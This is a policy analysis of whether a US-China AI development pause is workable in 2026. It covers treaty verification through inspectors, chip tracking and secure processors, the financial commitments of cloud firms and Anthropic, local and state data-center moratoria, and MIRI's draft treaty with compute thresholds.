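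The same imbalance makes a pause less attractive to Beijing because it would freeze China in second place. A country that expects less influence after a race also expects less from an agreement that preserves the existing balance. The agreement Gan models lasts only until month 10.8 if the leader would win 55 percent of strategic control in a race instead of half, and until month 2.9 if the leader would win 60 percent. The weaker side is more tempted to cheat and will spend less on monitoring.

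China would also have to worry about American cheating. In Gan's main example, China has a fixed 12 months to respond, which is probably more time than it would have. Suppose instead that an American breakout becomes decisive once it has made as much progress as a full-speed program makes in the first 12 months of the scenario. As American compute grows, China's time to respond then shrinks to about 7 months after one year and less than 4 months after two, and the agreement ends at month 12.4. The buildout at sites like Colossus 2 therefore weakens an agreement even if China adds no chips.

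Gan does not calculate the combined effect of a longer American response window and a less satisfied China. The longer window makes it easier for the United States to offer a pause, but China's dissatisfaction gives it reason to ask for something in return, such as access to chips. Granting that access would shorten the window again.

### Chips in third countries

Sovereign data-center projects add places where either side might cheat. If American compute grows 2.6-fold a year until the start of 2028, the 2 million H100-equivalents planned for Stargate UAE will equal about 2 percent of the American total, slightly more than Gan's follower has. An American or Chinese laboratory could rent those chips, though hosting them would not make the Emirates a rival.

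OpenAI will use Stargate UAE, so Chinese inspectors would want access to it to verify an American pause. No user of the Johor Bahru site in Malaysia is publicly known, so both governments would want to find out who uses it. The Emirates and Malaysia would have to agree to the inspections, even though they might not be parties to the US-China agreement.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that export controls make monitoring easier by concentrating compute under fewer governments. Spreading data centers among allies would work against this. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues for a broader coalition of democracies that can outcompete authoritarian countries across the AI supply chain. If its members acted together, the coalition could make commitments covering most of the world's chips; otherwise, the United States would have to negotiate with its partners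 as well as with China.

MIRI wants a treaty to cover every country. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, its researcher Aaron Scher argues that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. For a shorter pause at the current frontier, an agreement between the United States, China, and the countries that host the largest data centers might be enough, because smaller countries could not catch up before the pause ended.

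### How would inspectors check?

Inspectors would first have to locate the chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they could start immediately by visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. They could also estimate a chip's location remotely from how quickly it responds to servers in known places. This would require better protection against tampering, because someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. According to the survey, tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for hidden data centers, since few companies make advanced chips.

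It is harder to establish what the chips are doing. Among the methods in the survey are:

- **Re-running work.** A data center keeps a register of its computations, and inspectors repeat a sample to check that the register is true. Both countries would need a facility that they trusted not to leak the code or data.
- **Slower connections.** Groups of, for example, 128 chips keep fast links among themselves but get very slow links to the outside. They can still answer users' questions but cannot efficiently join a large training run.
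- **Secure processors.** A tamper-resistant device beside each AI chip records or restricts its activity. Engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

Slower connections need only small changes to current technology, but a developer might still use the separated chips to improve an existing model, because reinforcement learning works well over slow links. Inferring a chip's activity from its power consumption would be less intrusive, but according to the survey, a determined government could probably disguise that activity.

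Most of the tools in the survey needed years of research, and by 2026 only a few had reached the pilot stage. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on them. One company, Amodo, is building a system to re-run computations on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* also describes a testbed at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its results, including failures. Both projects are far below the scale a treaty would require, since Colossus 2 alone has more than 440,000 chips.

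The think tank IFP recommends that the US government and industry set up a consortium to develop verification tools, with shared test hardware and one fully verifiable data center. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* calls verification an "orphaned problem", meaning influential people have noticed it but have not come together to solve it.

Human inspectors could replace much of this technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China send inspectors into each other's laboratories. The inspectors could question employees and read, but not change, internal messages, code and records of computing jobs. Most laboratories already keep detailed logs for their own use. Records from chip manufacturers, satellite images and electricity data would help inspectors look for undeclared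 sites.

Placing inspectors in AI laboratories seems the most practical option for an agreement in the next year or two, because inspections can cover experiments and reinforcement learning as well as large training runs. They also expose nearly everything a company knows. AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal most of these secrets through spies, bribed employees and cyberattacks. But in Gan's model, anything that increases diffusion shortens the follower's catch-up time. Chinese inspectors in American laboratories could therefore shorten China's catch-up time, which the inspections were meant to protect.

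### Doubts about an agreement

Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan's monitoring cost includes only resources, not this loss of secrecy. Including it would raise *η*, and in the example, doubling *η* rules out an agreement from the first day.

*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes Anthropic's proposal as extremely complex arms control and puts the shortage of time first among the obstacles. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. AI Frontiers points out in response that American and Russian inspectors counted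 warheads at each other's bases under a treaty for more than two decades. But warheads did not become harder to detect while the treaty was in force, whereas a secret AI program would speed up with every shipment of chips.

Specialists disagree about whether the two governments should discuss a slowdown. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practices on problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, with export controls left out. Talks in Geneva stalled in 2024, and to avoid a repeat they recommend sending senior officials along with technical experts. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urges both governments to discuss slowing development as well. China may also prefer to work through its own organisations. Brookings'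 *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that China hopes to build alternative institutions for governing AI.

Official talks between the United States and China have so far been modest. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to open a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow development.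 The countries could eventually use the incident channel to warn each other about a secret program, but neither has yet promised to let the other's inspectors look for one.

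## Do the money already committed and the revenue it needs rule out a pause?

AI companies would have to keep paying for their data centers during a pause. People who argue that the companies could not afford this often combine money already spent, signed contracts and expected profits from future models, though each affects the cost of a pause differently.

### Spent, owed and expected

A company deciding whether to pause should base the decision on how much its data center could earn from now on. It should ignore the money it has already spent on the site, which is a sunk cost that it cannot recover whether or not it pauses.

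Idle chips would have lost value in 2023 too, but the sums are now much larger. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. If that equipment lasts four to six years, it would lose $2.3 billion to $3.4 billion of its value over six idle months.

Once a company signs a contract, it can no longer avoid the future payments. Suppose a company owes $20 billion a year in rent. Before rent, it would earn $30 billion if it kept training new models and $25 billion if it paused. Pausing would cost it $5 billion, and the rent doesn't change that figure because it is due either way. If the company would earn only $15 billion during the pause, pausing would cost it $15 billion and leave it $5 billion short of the rent. Commitments therefore don't add to the cost of a pause, but they can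 bankrupt a company if the pause reduces its income too much.

Spending that nobody has contracted for yet depends on expectations. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American AI projects will require about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, a larger share of the economy than the railroad boom took. Companies could still cancel much of this spending. The energy analyst Ben Hertz-Shargel told Munis (*‘A bend in the trajectory’*, 2026) that developers were actively working on only a third of the projects in the US pipeline and that many of the others would never be built.

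A company that drops an unsigned project saves the money but loses the profit it expected. Lower profit expectations can hurt it immediately if it depends on outside finance. Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026, while it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment (Moltzen, 2026, *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge*). Investors who expected less revenue from future models would probably demand better terms to cover such a gap, or refuse to cover it.

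A pause is thus costly mainly because it delays the revenue from better models. The contracts a company has signed determine how much of that revenue it can afford to lose.

### What the cloud companies have signed

In *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), the credit-rating agency Moody's counted $969 billion in future lease payments at Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle at the end of 2025. Leases that had not yet started made up $662 billion of this, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Moody's warned that leasing reduces the companies' flexibility if conditions change quickly, because they cannot sell or borrow against buildings they do not own.

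The US Federal Reserve published a larger total in November 2026. It added Broadcom and Nvidia to the five companies and included purchase contracts and guarantees. As Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports, these obligations exceed $3 trillion and do not appear as debt on the companies' balance sheets. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the figure from company filings:

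| Obligation, mid-2026 | Amount | When the company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Leases that have not started | $1.14 trillion | Over the lease, once it starts |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | Mostly as suppliers deliver |
| Guarantees for other companies | $115 billion | Only if a tenant defaults or a similar event occurs |

The total overstates what a pause would put at risk. It adds up payments due over decades at face value, and Alphabet's $707 billion of purchase contracts includes energy and content as well as hardware. But some of the purchase contracts are take-or-pay agreements, which require the buyer to pay for an agreed quantity even if it no longer wants it.

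Some leases are also more flexible than their size suggests. Meta's leases for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana start in 2029 and initially run for four years, at a cost of $12.3 billion, with options to extend them to 20 years. In return, Meta guaranteed the value of the buildings, with a guarantee that starts at about $28 billion and declines over time. If Meta left when the guaranteed value was $20 billion and the buildings were worth $12 billion, it could owe the owner the $8 billion difference.

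A six-month pause in 2027 would end before these leases began. A long pause could reduce the value of AI data centers in general, and Meta would then owe the most when it had the least use for the buildings.

Guarantees can also spread one company's trouble to others. Alphabet guarantees $48 billion of other companies' data-center rent (Sean, 2026, *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*). If a tenant defaults, Alphabet pays and takes over the space. In August, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio where OpenAI is to be a tenant.

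Banks and insurers are also exposed. The Federal Reserve found that the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-center developers, utilities and related borrowers. Life insurers and bond funds hold some of the riskier debt. A government that ordered a long pause would therefore have to consider its effect on the financial system as well as on the AI companies.

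### Anthropic's commitments and revenue

AI laboratories have less income to fall back on than the cloud companies. Anthropic disclosed in November 2026, before its planned stock market listing, that it had committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments.

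Adding these sums to the cloud companies' commitments could count the same hardware twice. Amazon, for example, pays for buildings and chips that Anthropic has promised to rent. If Anthropic could not pay, Amazon would have to find another customer for them.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $17 billion, 47 percent more than in the second. It still made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company mainly blamed compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long-term contracts. It also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

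Anthropic could easily survive six months if its revenue and costs stayed where they were. It would lose about $1.1 billion, less than 1 percent of the $146.6 billion it had in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

Costs will rise, because the contracted capacity has yet to arrive. Spread evenly over ten years, the length of Anthropic's contract with Amazon, $895 billion in payments comes to about $90 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's rate is $68 billion a year, so it could not make those payments without growing. Another quarter of 47 percent growth would raise the annual rate to $100 billion, enough to cover the payments but not necessarily salaries and other costs. Whether Anthropic could afford a longer pause therefore depends on how much it could grow by selling the models it already has.

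An AI company may also be able to leave some contracts early. Anthropic rents Colossus capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, up to $45 billion in total. According to the financial site inter.capital, either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. If so, Anthropic's firm obligation at any moment is less than $4 billion.

### Moving the training chips to customers

The main reply to the financial objection is that a pause on training would still let data centers serve customers with existing models. Billy Leung, an investment strategist at Global X, made a version of this argument to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn in September 2026. He said that if new capabilities arrived somewhat more slowly while AI use kept growing, the industry could shift from spending on data centers to earning money from the ones it had built.

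A simple case shows when this works. Suppose a company uses half its compute to serve customers and half for research and training, roughly OpenAI's split in 2025. The company stops all research and training and gives that compute to customers, which doubles what it can sell. Its costs stay about the same, because it pays for the chips either way. Its revenue changes as follows:

revenue after ÷ revenue before = *s* × *M*^(−1/*ε*) × (1 − *d*)

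Here *s* is the growth in the company's sales volume, in this case 2, and *M* is the growth in the whole market's. The elasticity of demand, *ε*, measures how strongly customers respond to price. At an elasticity of 2, a 1 percent price cut makes them buy about 2 percent more. The last term, *d*, is the discount customers expect if rivals offer better models.

If every company makes the same switch, *M* is also 2. If only this company switches and it has a quarter of the market, *M* is 1.25.

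| Elasticity of demand | All companies stop | It stops alone, no discount | It stops alone, 40% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (strong response to price) | +41% | +79% | +7% |
| 1 | 0% | +60% | −4% |
| 0.5 (weak response to price) | −50% | +28% | −23% |

If rivals stop too, nobody overtakes the company, but all the freed compute reaches the market at once and prices fall. If they continue, less new supply reaches the market and prices fall less, but the company has to sell an ageing model against better ones. With an elasticity of 1, stopping alone reduces revenue once the discount needed to sell that model exceeds 37.5 percent.

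A ban on only the largest training runs would have a much smaller effect. Those runs used roughly 5 percent of OpenAI's compute, as estimated earlier, so selling that compute to customers instead would increase the volume sold by about 10 percent. If all companies did this, their revenue could change by anywhere from a 5 percent rise to a 9 percent fall, depending on which of the three elasticities is used.

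Customers currently seem willing to buy more at existing prices. *Hyperscalers Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division says it is sold out into 2028. Anthropic is paying extra for compute at short notice. But some buyers are AI developers who want chips for training, so a pause would remove part of the demand that makes chips scarce. Prices are also already under pressure, with cheaper new models and contractual discounts taking about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

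Falling rents would hurt the owners of data centers but help labs that rent at short notice. The pause would then shift some of Anthropic's loss to the companies it rents from.

The table compares revenue with its level before the pause. The company would probably earn less than if it had continued development. Two more quarters of growth at Anthropic's recent rate would more than double its revenue, a larger increase than any in the table, though part of that growth would come from existing models even with a pause. Serving customers can help cover costs, but it probably cannot replace all the revenue that investors expect from future models.

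### Short pauses, long pauses and a cap on chips

During a pause of about six months, existing demand would probably absorb the chips, and most contracts would be unaffected. Companies would mainly lose time, and a company that stopped alone would also risk losing customers.

In a pause of several years, more of the contracted buildings would open and their rent would come due. Competitors could also catch up with the best existing models, leaving the leading laboratories with no better product to sell. Prices would then fall towards the cost of running the models. After four to six years, companies would have to decide whether to replace their chips without knowing when they could train again. The commitments are most dangerous in a long pause, because companies signed them expecting growth that might never come.

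A permanent cap on the number of chips might protect the value of data centers that are already running, because existing chips would become scarcer and their owners could charge more for them. Chipmakers and builders would lose the most. Nvidia had $279 billion of supply and capacity commitments in mid-2026 for products it might no longer be able to sell. Anthropic expects cheaper long-term capacity to replace its short-term rentals, but under a cap much of that capacity might never become available.

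Buyers would also have contracts for chips they were not allowed to install. Whether they still had to pay would depend on the law and the terms of each contract. A government could reduce the damage by exempting existing orders, but the cap would then have to be higher.

### Investors after the September appeals

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed. On the next trading day, shares in the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Samsung fell, SK Hynix by about 6 percent and Samsung by about 4 percent. AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) describes optimism about AI as the main driver of the past year's stock market gains. Charu Chanana, a strategist at Saxo Markets, told Wallstreetcn that investors had priced AI shares on the assumption of both strong demand and rapid technical progress, so even a possible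 delay was enough to make them sell.

One day's prices are weak evidence, partly because conflict in the Middle East was also unsettling markets. Some investors also thought guardrails could eventually benefit the industry, as Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026) reports. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring, doubted that other companies would slow down with the leaders. Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crisis, suggested that the safety warnings were hype meant to hide weakening growth.

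ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the profit motive among the obstacles to a slowdown, along with competition and opposition from President Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, although OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Going public would give Anthropic more cash to survive a pause, but it would also bring in shareholders who expected growth.

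The Federal Reserve surveyed 23 financial professionals in September and October, and 87 percent named AI as a significant risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in its May survey. The appeals may have contributed to the increase, but so may the rapid growth in borrowing. Lenders still kept financing construction. Moltzen reports that four companies raised $50 billion and another €15 billion for the buildout between 29 October and 5 November.

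## Can limits on new data centers do the work of a pause?

Lenders were still financing data centers in late 2026, but companies were finding it harder to get permission to build them. A town or state can refuse a permit without a treaty or any knowledge of how an AI model works, and anyone can see whether a building is going up. But limits on construction slow AI only indirectly, by reducing the compute that developers will have in later years.

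### Why the opposition appeared

In 2023, people who worried about AI had nothing nearby to vote against. GPT-4's cluster drew about 20 megawatts, and few people outside the industry knew where it was. Colossus 2 draws more than sixty times as much power. Voters complain about such sites' demand for water and electricity, the land they cover, and the noise of their cooling systems and generators (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

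Subsidies added to the anger. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that a sales tax exemption for data centers will cost Texas close to $3.3 billion. A local organiser told Ruddock that rural voters resented officials who gave billions to data centers while saying there was no money for schools.

By March 2026, more than 100 American communities had enacted moratoria and 12 states were considering them, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). The total is probably much higher now, because that count predates the best-known city and state measures.

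### State and city limits

Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on large data centers in April 2026. JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026) lists votes of 79 to 62 in the House and 21 to 13 in the Senate. The bill would have stopped state agencies and municipalities from approving data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027.

Governor Janet Mills vetoed Maine's data center moratorium on 24 April. She agreed that a moratorium was appropriate but wanted an exception for a project in the town of Jay that had strong local support (Budion 2026, *Gov. Mills vetoes landmark data center ban*). The House had rejected an exemption by 115 to 29 (Tom's Hardware, *Maine governor vetoes bill that bans large new data centers*), but the bill's supporters were well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto. Maine's next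 governor, Hannah Pingree, has also called for a pause.

On 9 June, the Seattle City Council voted unanimously to stop accepting applications for large data centers for a year. The vote followed proposals from four companies for five sites with a combined maximum demand of 369 megawatts, according to the council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* (2026). GeekWire's *This is Seattle's position on AI* reports that more than 50 people testified that day and none spoke in favor of data centers. Minneapolis, Denver, Baltimore and Indianapolis already had their own pauses.

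New York became the first state with a moratorium in force when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order on 14 July. It suspends state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more until officials complete a study of their effects. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline. MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* reports that projects can go ahead if their permit applications were already complete. The state legislature also passed a one-year moratorium with a lower size threshold, and Gadget Review's *New York Bans New Data Centers For One Year* reports that Hochul has until December to sign or veto it.

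| Measure | Date in 2026 | Size limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine bill | April | 20 megawatts | Governor vetoed it |
| Seattle ordinance | 9 June | 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 megawatts) | In force for one year |
| New York executive order | 14 July | 50 megawatts | In force until the study is complete |
| New York bill | Before December | 20 megawatts | Passed the legislature |
| Bans in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | 3 November | 25 megawatts | Voters approved them |

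These thresholds are better suited to managing power grids than to limiting AI. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, a data center just under 20 megawatts could hold about 18,000 H100-equivalents after allowing for cooling, enough to repeat GPT-4's training in less than six weeks.

Companies can also plan around the limits by building smaller sites. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’*, reports that the investment bank Morgan Stanley found that opposition rises disproportionately with a project's size and saw a strategic case for staying below the thresholds where possible. Matching the power of the Abilene site would take about 22 sites of just under 50 megawatts each. A company could connect them for a single training run, though this would be harder than using one campus.

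### Data centers in the midterms

Data centers were a major issue in the elections of 3 November 2026, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Trapnell counted 41 local ballot measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio, while Ruddock counted thirteen states. Of Trapnell's 41 votes, the industry lost all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

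Candidates for governor who had called for moratoriums won in Texas, Georgia and Maine. Texas and Georgia matter more for AI than Maine, because they host two of the five largest sites in Epoch AI's ranking. Support for moratoriums also crossed party lines, as New Hampshire's Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, called for one and won re-election.

*How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites a Newsweek analysis that found the strongest supporters of faster data-center development were the most likely to lose their seats. But Republicans lost heavily overall, and the Trump administration had promoted the buildout, so the pattern may partly reflect the national swing against the party. Ruddock herself cautions that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race, and says voters were also concerned about the cost of living and corruption. The ballot measures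 are better evidence because people voted on data centers alone, although towns that hold such votes probably have more opposition than most.

### Electricity bills or AI?

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argues in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) that the election results reflect voters' desire for a pause on AI development itself. He founded Evitable, a nonprofit that warns the public about AI, and wants an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium.

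Polls on construction and polls on AI measure different things. In October, Bowling Green State University found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. Someone could support a ban because of electricity prices without objecting to a more capable model being trained elsewhere. On AI itself, Krueger cites September polls by The Wall Street Journal and Politico as evidence that Americans of all political views favor a pause. He adds that most Americans, including 70 percent of Democrats, want American companies to pause even on their own until Congress acts.

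These polls support his claim that a pause is popular, but they don't show that this popularity explains the votes against data centers. Support for a pause was already high in 2023, when Tegmark cited a poll with two-thirds in favour. Since then, the buildout has given people a way to act on their worries about AI, as well as several reasons unrelated to AI to oppose data centers.

Seattle councilmember Debora Juarez said she would halt AI development entirely if she could, according to *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026), a Seattle Times opinion piece that dismisses the city's pause as symbolic. Morgan Stanley names affordability, the environment and quality of life as the main causes of resistance to data centers. It separates complaints developers can address through a project's design, such as water use, from "societal objections" they cannot.

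Companies can settle a dispute over electricity bills by paying more. In September the House of Representatives voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill on who pays for data centers' electricity, as Hale (2026) reports in *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*. Democrats then blocked it in the Senate, where their leader, Chuck Schumer, called it "toothless". A stronger bipartisan proposal, the GRID Act, would keep new data centers of 20 megawatts or more off the public grid and require them to supply their own power. Colossus 2 already relies on its own gas turbines. If such a law satisfied most opponents, construction could continue with much less resistance.

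### The proposed national moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez link the two concerns in a bill they announced in March 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders) cites the 2023 pause letter as one of the reasons for acting. The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide. It covers any site used to develop or run AI "at scale", as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Connected sites under common ownership count as one, so a company could not avoid the ban by dividing a campus into smaller buildings.

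The moratorium has no end date. Congress would first have to pass laws that:

- require the federal government to approve AI products before release;
- protect workers from job losses and share AI companies' wealth with the public;
- prevent new data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, and let affected communities reject them.

The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. This makes it much closer to an AI pause than the state measures, which could end after a study of water and electricity without changing anything about AI safety. But it doesn't limit training on existing chips. Its approval requirement would apply before a product's release, by which time the developer has already trained the model and may be using it internally.

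Turner Lee and West (2026) of the Brookings Institution argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that companies need to be accountable for what they do. Sanders partly answers this objection by using the moratorium to pressure Congress to create oversight. But oversight would arrive only after Congress agreed on a long list of difficult laws. In the meantime, the energy department would publish quarterly reports on each site's power, water, emissions, noise and jobs. These would help inspectors find large sites but would not show how many chips a site holds or what the chips are computing.

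CASSE, a group that advocates for an economy that does not depend on growth, promotes another proposal, the Limits to AI Act. In *Beyond a moratorium* (Resilience, 2026), Kirsten Stade presents the act as a response to both the danger of losing control of AI and the pollution, energy use and water use of data centers.

Sanders's bill has gained supporters but has not become law. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that a group of current and newly elected House Democrats urged Congress on 17 November to pass it. The Republican senator Josh Hawley also called for a moratorium in November. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) lists several senators who might join him, but most have backed only local limits or rules on costs. The economist Matt Hasan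 told the magazine that a coalition demanding accountability is not the same as one prepared to halt construction nationally.

Morgan Stanley expected in August that Washington would not impose a national moratorium, because doing so would weaken the United States against China. The elections have made a vote in Congress more likely, but President Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

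### What construction limits do to AI progress

A simple calculation shows how much the type of limit matters. Suppose that 40 million H100-equivalents are operating worldwide at the start of 2027, 30 million of them in the United States, and that both the American and the foreign stock would grow 2.6-fold a year without a limit. Suppose also that a project takes 18 months from permit to first computations.

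| Rule from January 2027 | World total, end of 2027 (millions) | World total, end of 2028 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 104 | 270 |
| No new US permits for one year | 104 | 193 |
| All US construction stops, and half of the blocked capacity moves abroad | 80 | 184 |
| All US construction stops, and none of it moves | 56 | 98 |
| Construction stops worldwide | 40 | 40 |

A one-year stop on permits would end six months before it reduced the compute in use, because projects that already have permits would keep opening until mid-2028. The Sanders bill would act faster because it would also stop work on unfinished sites. Limits in a single city have very little effect. Seattle's five proposed sites could have held roughly 340,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1 percent of the compute in operation worldwide, and the companies can look for land elsewhere.

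Even a worldwide stop to data-center construction would leave all 40 million H100-equivalents running. Under the square-root rule from Gan's model, developers with growing compute would complete about 15 months' worth of research, measured at today's speed, in the first year and 40 months' worth in two years. With no new compute, they would complete 12 months' worth in the first year and 24 in two years. A construction freeze would keep added compute from speeding up research, but research would continue, and better methods would still accelerate it with or without a freeze.

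Developers could also train larger models on the chips they already have. At the utilisation assumed earlier, Colossus 2 could in 90 days complete a training run about three times the size of the largest run of 2026. The freeze would limit the size of new models only once developers were already training at the largest sites for as long as they practically could.

Construction limits would be more useful alongside a pause on training. They would reduce the compute overhang and the advantage a country could gain by cheating. A limit in only one country would be less effective, because construction could move abroad. Sanders's export ban is meant to prevent that, but most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, so the ban's effect would depend on whether the United States could also control shipments from Taiwan to other countries.

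Morgan Stanley's concern about China depends heavily on how long a freeze lasts. Chinese companies' compute grew about 2.2-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. If it kept growing at that rate while the American stock stayed at 30 million H100-equivalents, the United States would still have more than five times as much compute as Chinese companies at the end of 2027. They would catch up around the start of 2030. Smuggled chips or rented capacity abroad would bring that date forward, while an effective export ban would delay it.

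The economist Raghuram Rajan questions how much users would lose from a slower buildout. In *Was für eine Atempause beim Bau von Rechenzentren spricht* (Tageblatt, 2026), he observes that most businesses are adopting AI slowly and asks why laboratories devote so much compute to models whose abilities few customers can fully use. He says part of the reason is that each laboratory hopes to be the first with a model that can improve itself. But compute is already scarce, so a freeze would probably raise prices for existing services too.

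### Targeting chips instead of buildings

Krueger agrees that a moratorium on new data centers is not enough. He and his co-authors propose a "hardwired" pause, in which manufacturers stop making chips that can train models and produce "inference-only" chips instead. These would run only approved models, so a thief or smuggler could not use them to develop a more capable model. Governments would also replace the chips already in use, which a moratorium on new data centers would not affect.

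This would make a secret program much harder but would not rule one out. Krueger's team estimates that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. With about 50 million H100-equivalents delivered by the end of 2026, up to 50,000 could remain outside their control. A group that controlled all of these could repeat GPT-4's training in two weeks, but would need almost two and a half years for a run as large as the biggest of 2026.

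Replacing the chips would also take time. Epoch AI estimates that re-equipping a chip factory takes about two years. Manufacturers would first have to design chips that owners could not convert back to training. Until the new chips arrived, governments would still need a separate rule to stop companies from training on the old ones.

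## How did those who want a halt rewrite their proposals?

Krueger and other advocates now want governments to control the chips. In 2023 the signatories of the pause letter asked laboratories to stop voluntarily for six months. Under the strictest proposal today, the halt could last for decades, and governments would have to register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

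### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 letter, released its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025.

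A six-month pause ends whether or not anyone has learned to make AI safer. The Statement avoids this problem by setting conditions instead of an end date, which turns the pause into a halt, a change Tegmark had already argued for in 2023. But the Statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists agree, or how much public support would be enough.

They also leave out what a government would need to enforce a ban, such as a compute threshold, a system of inspection and rules about chips. In one respect the Statement asks for less than the letter did. The letter set its limit at an existing model, GPT-4, so it would probably have affected Google's plans within months. Under a ban on superintelligence, laboratories could keep training larger models until somebody decided that a planned model would be superintelligent.

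### A draft treaty

Researchers at MIRI tried to fill these gaps with a draft treaty. Scher and colleagues (2025) published the first version in November and presented a revised version at a 2026 conference as an example of what the Statement's ban could look like in practice. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, each with a veto. The halt would end only when researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems and broadly agreed on methods for controlling superintelligence. It could therefore last much longer than the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

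Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training.

| Computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | States must prevent it |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model that predates the treaty | States must prevent it |
| Other training above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
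| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval necessary |

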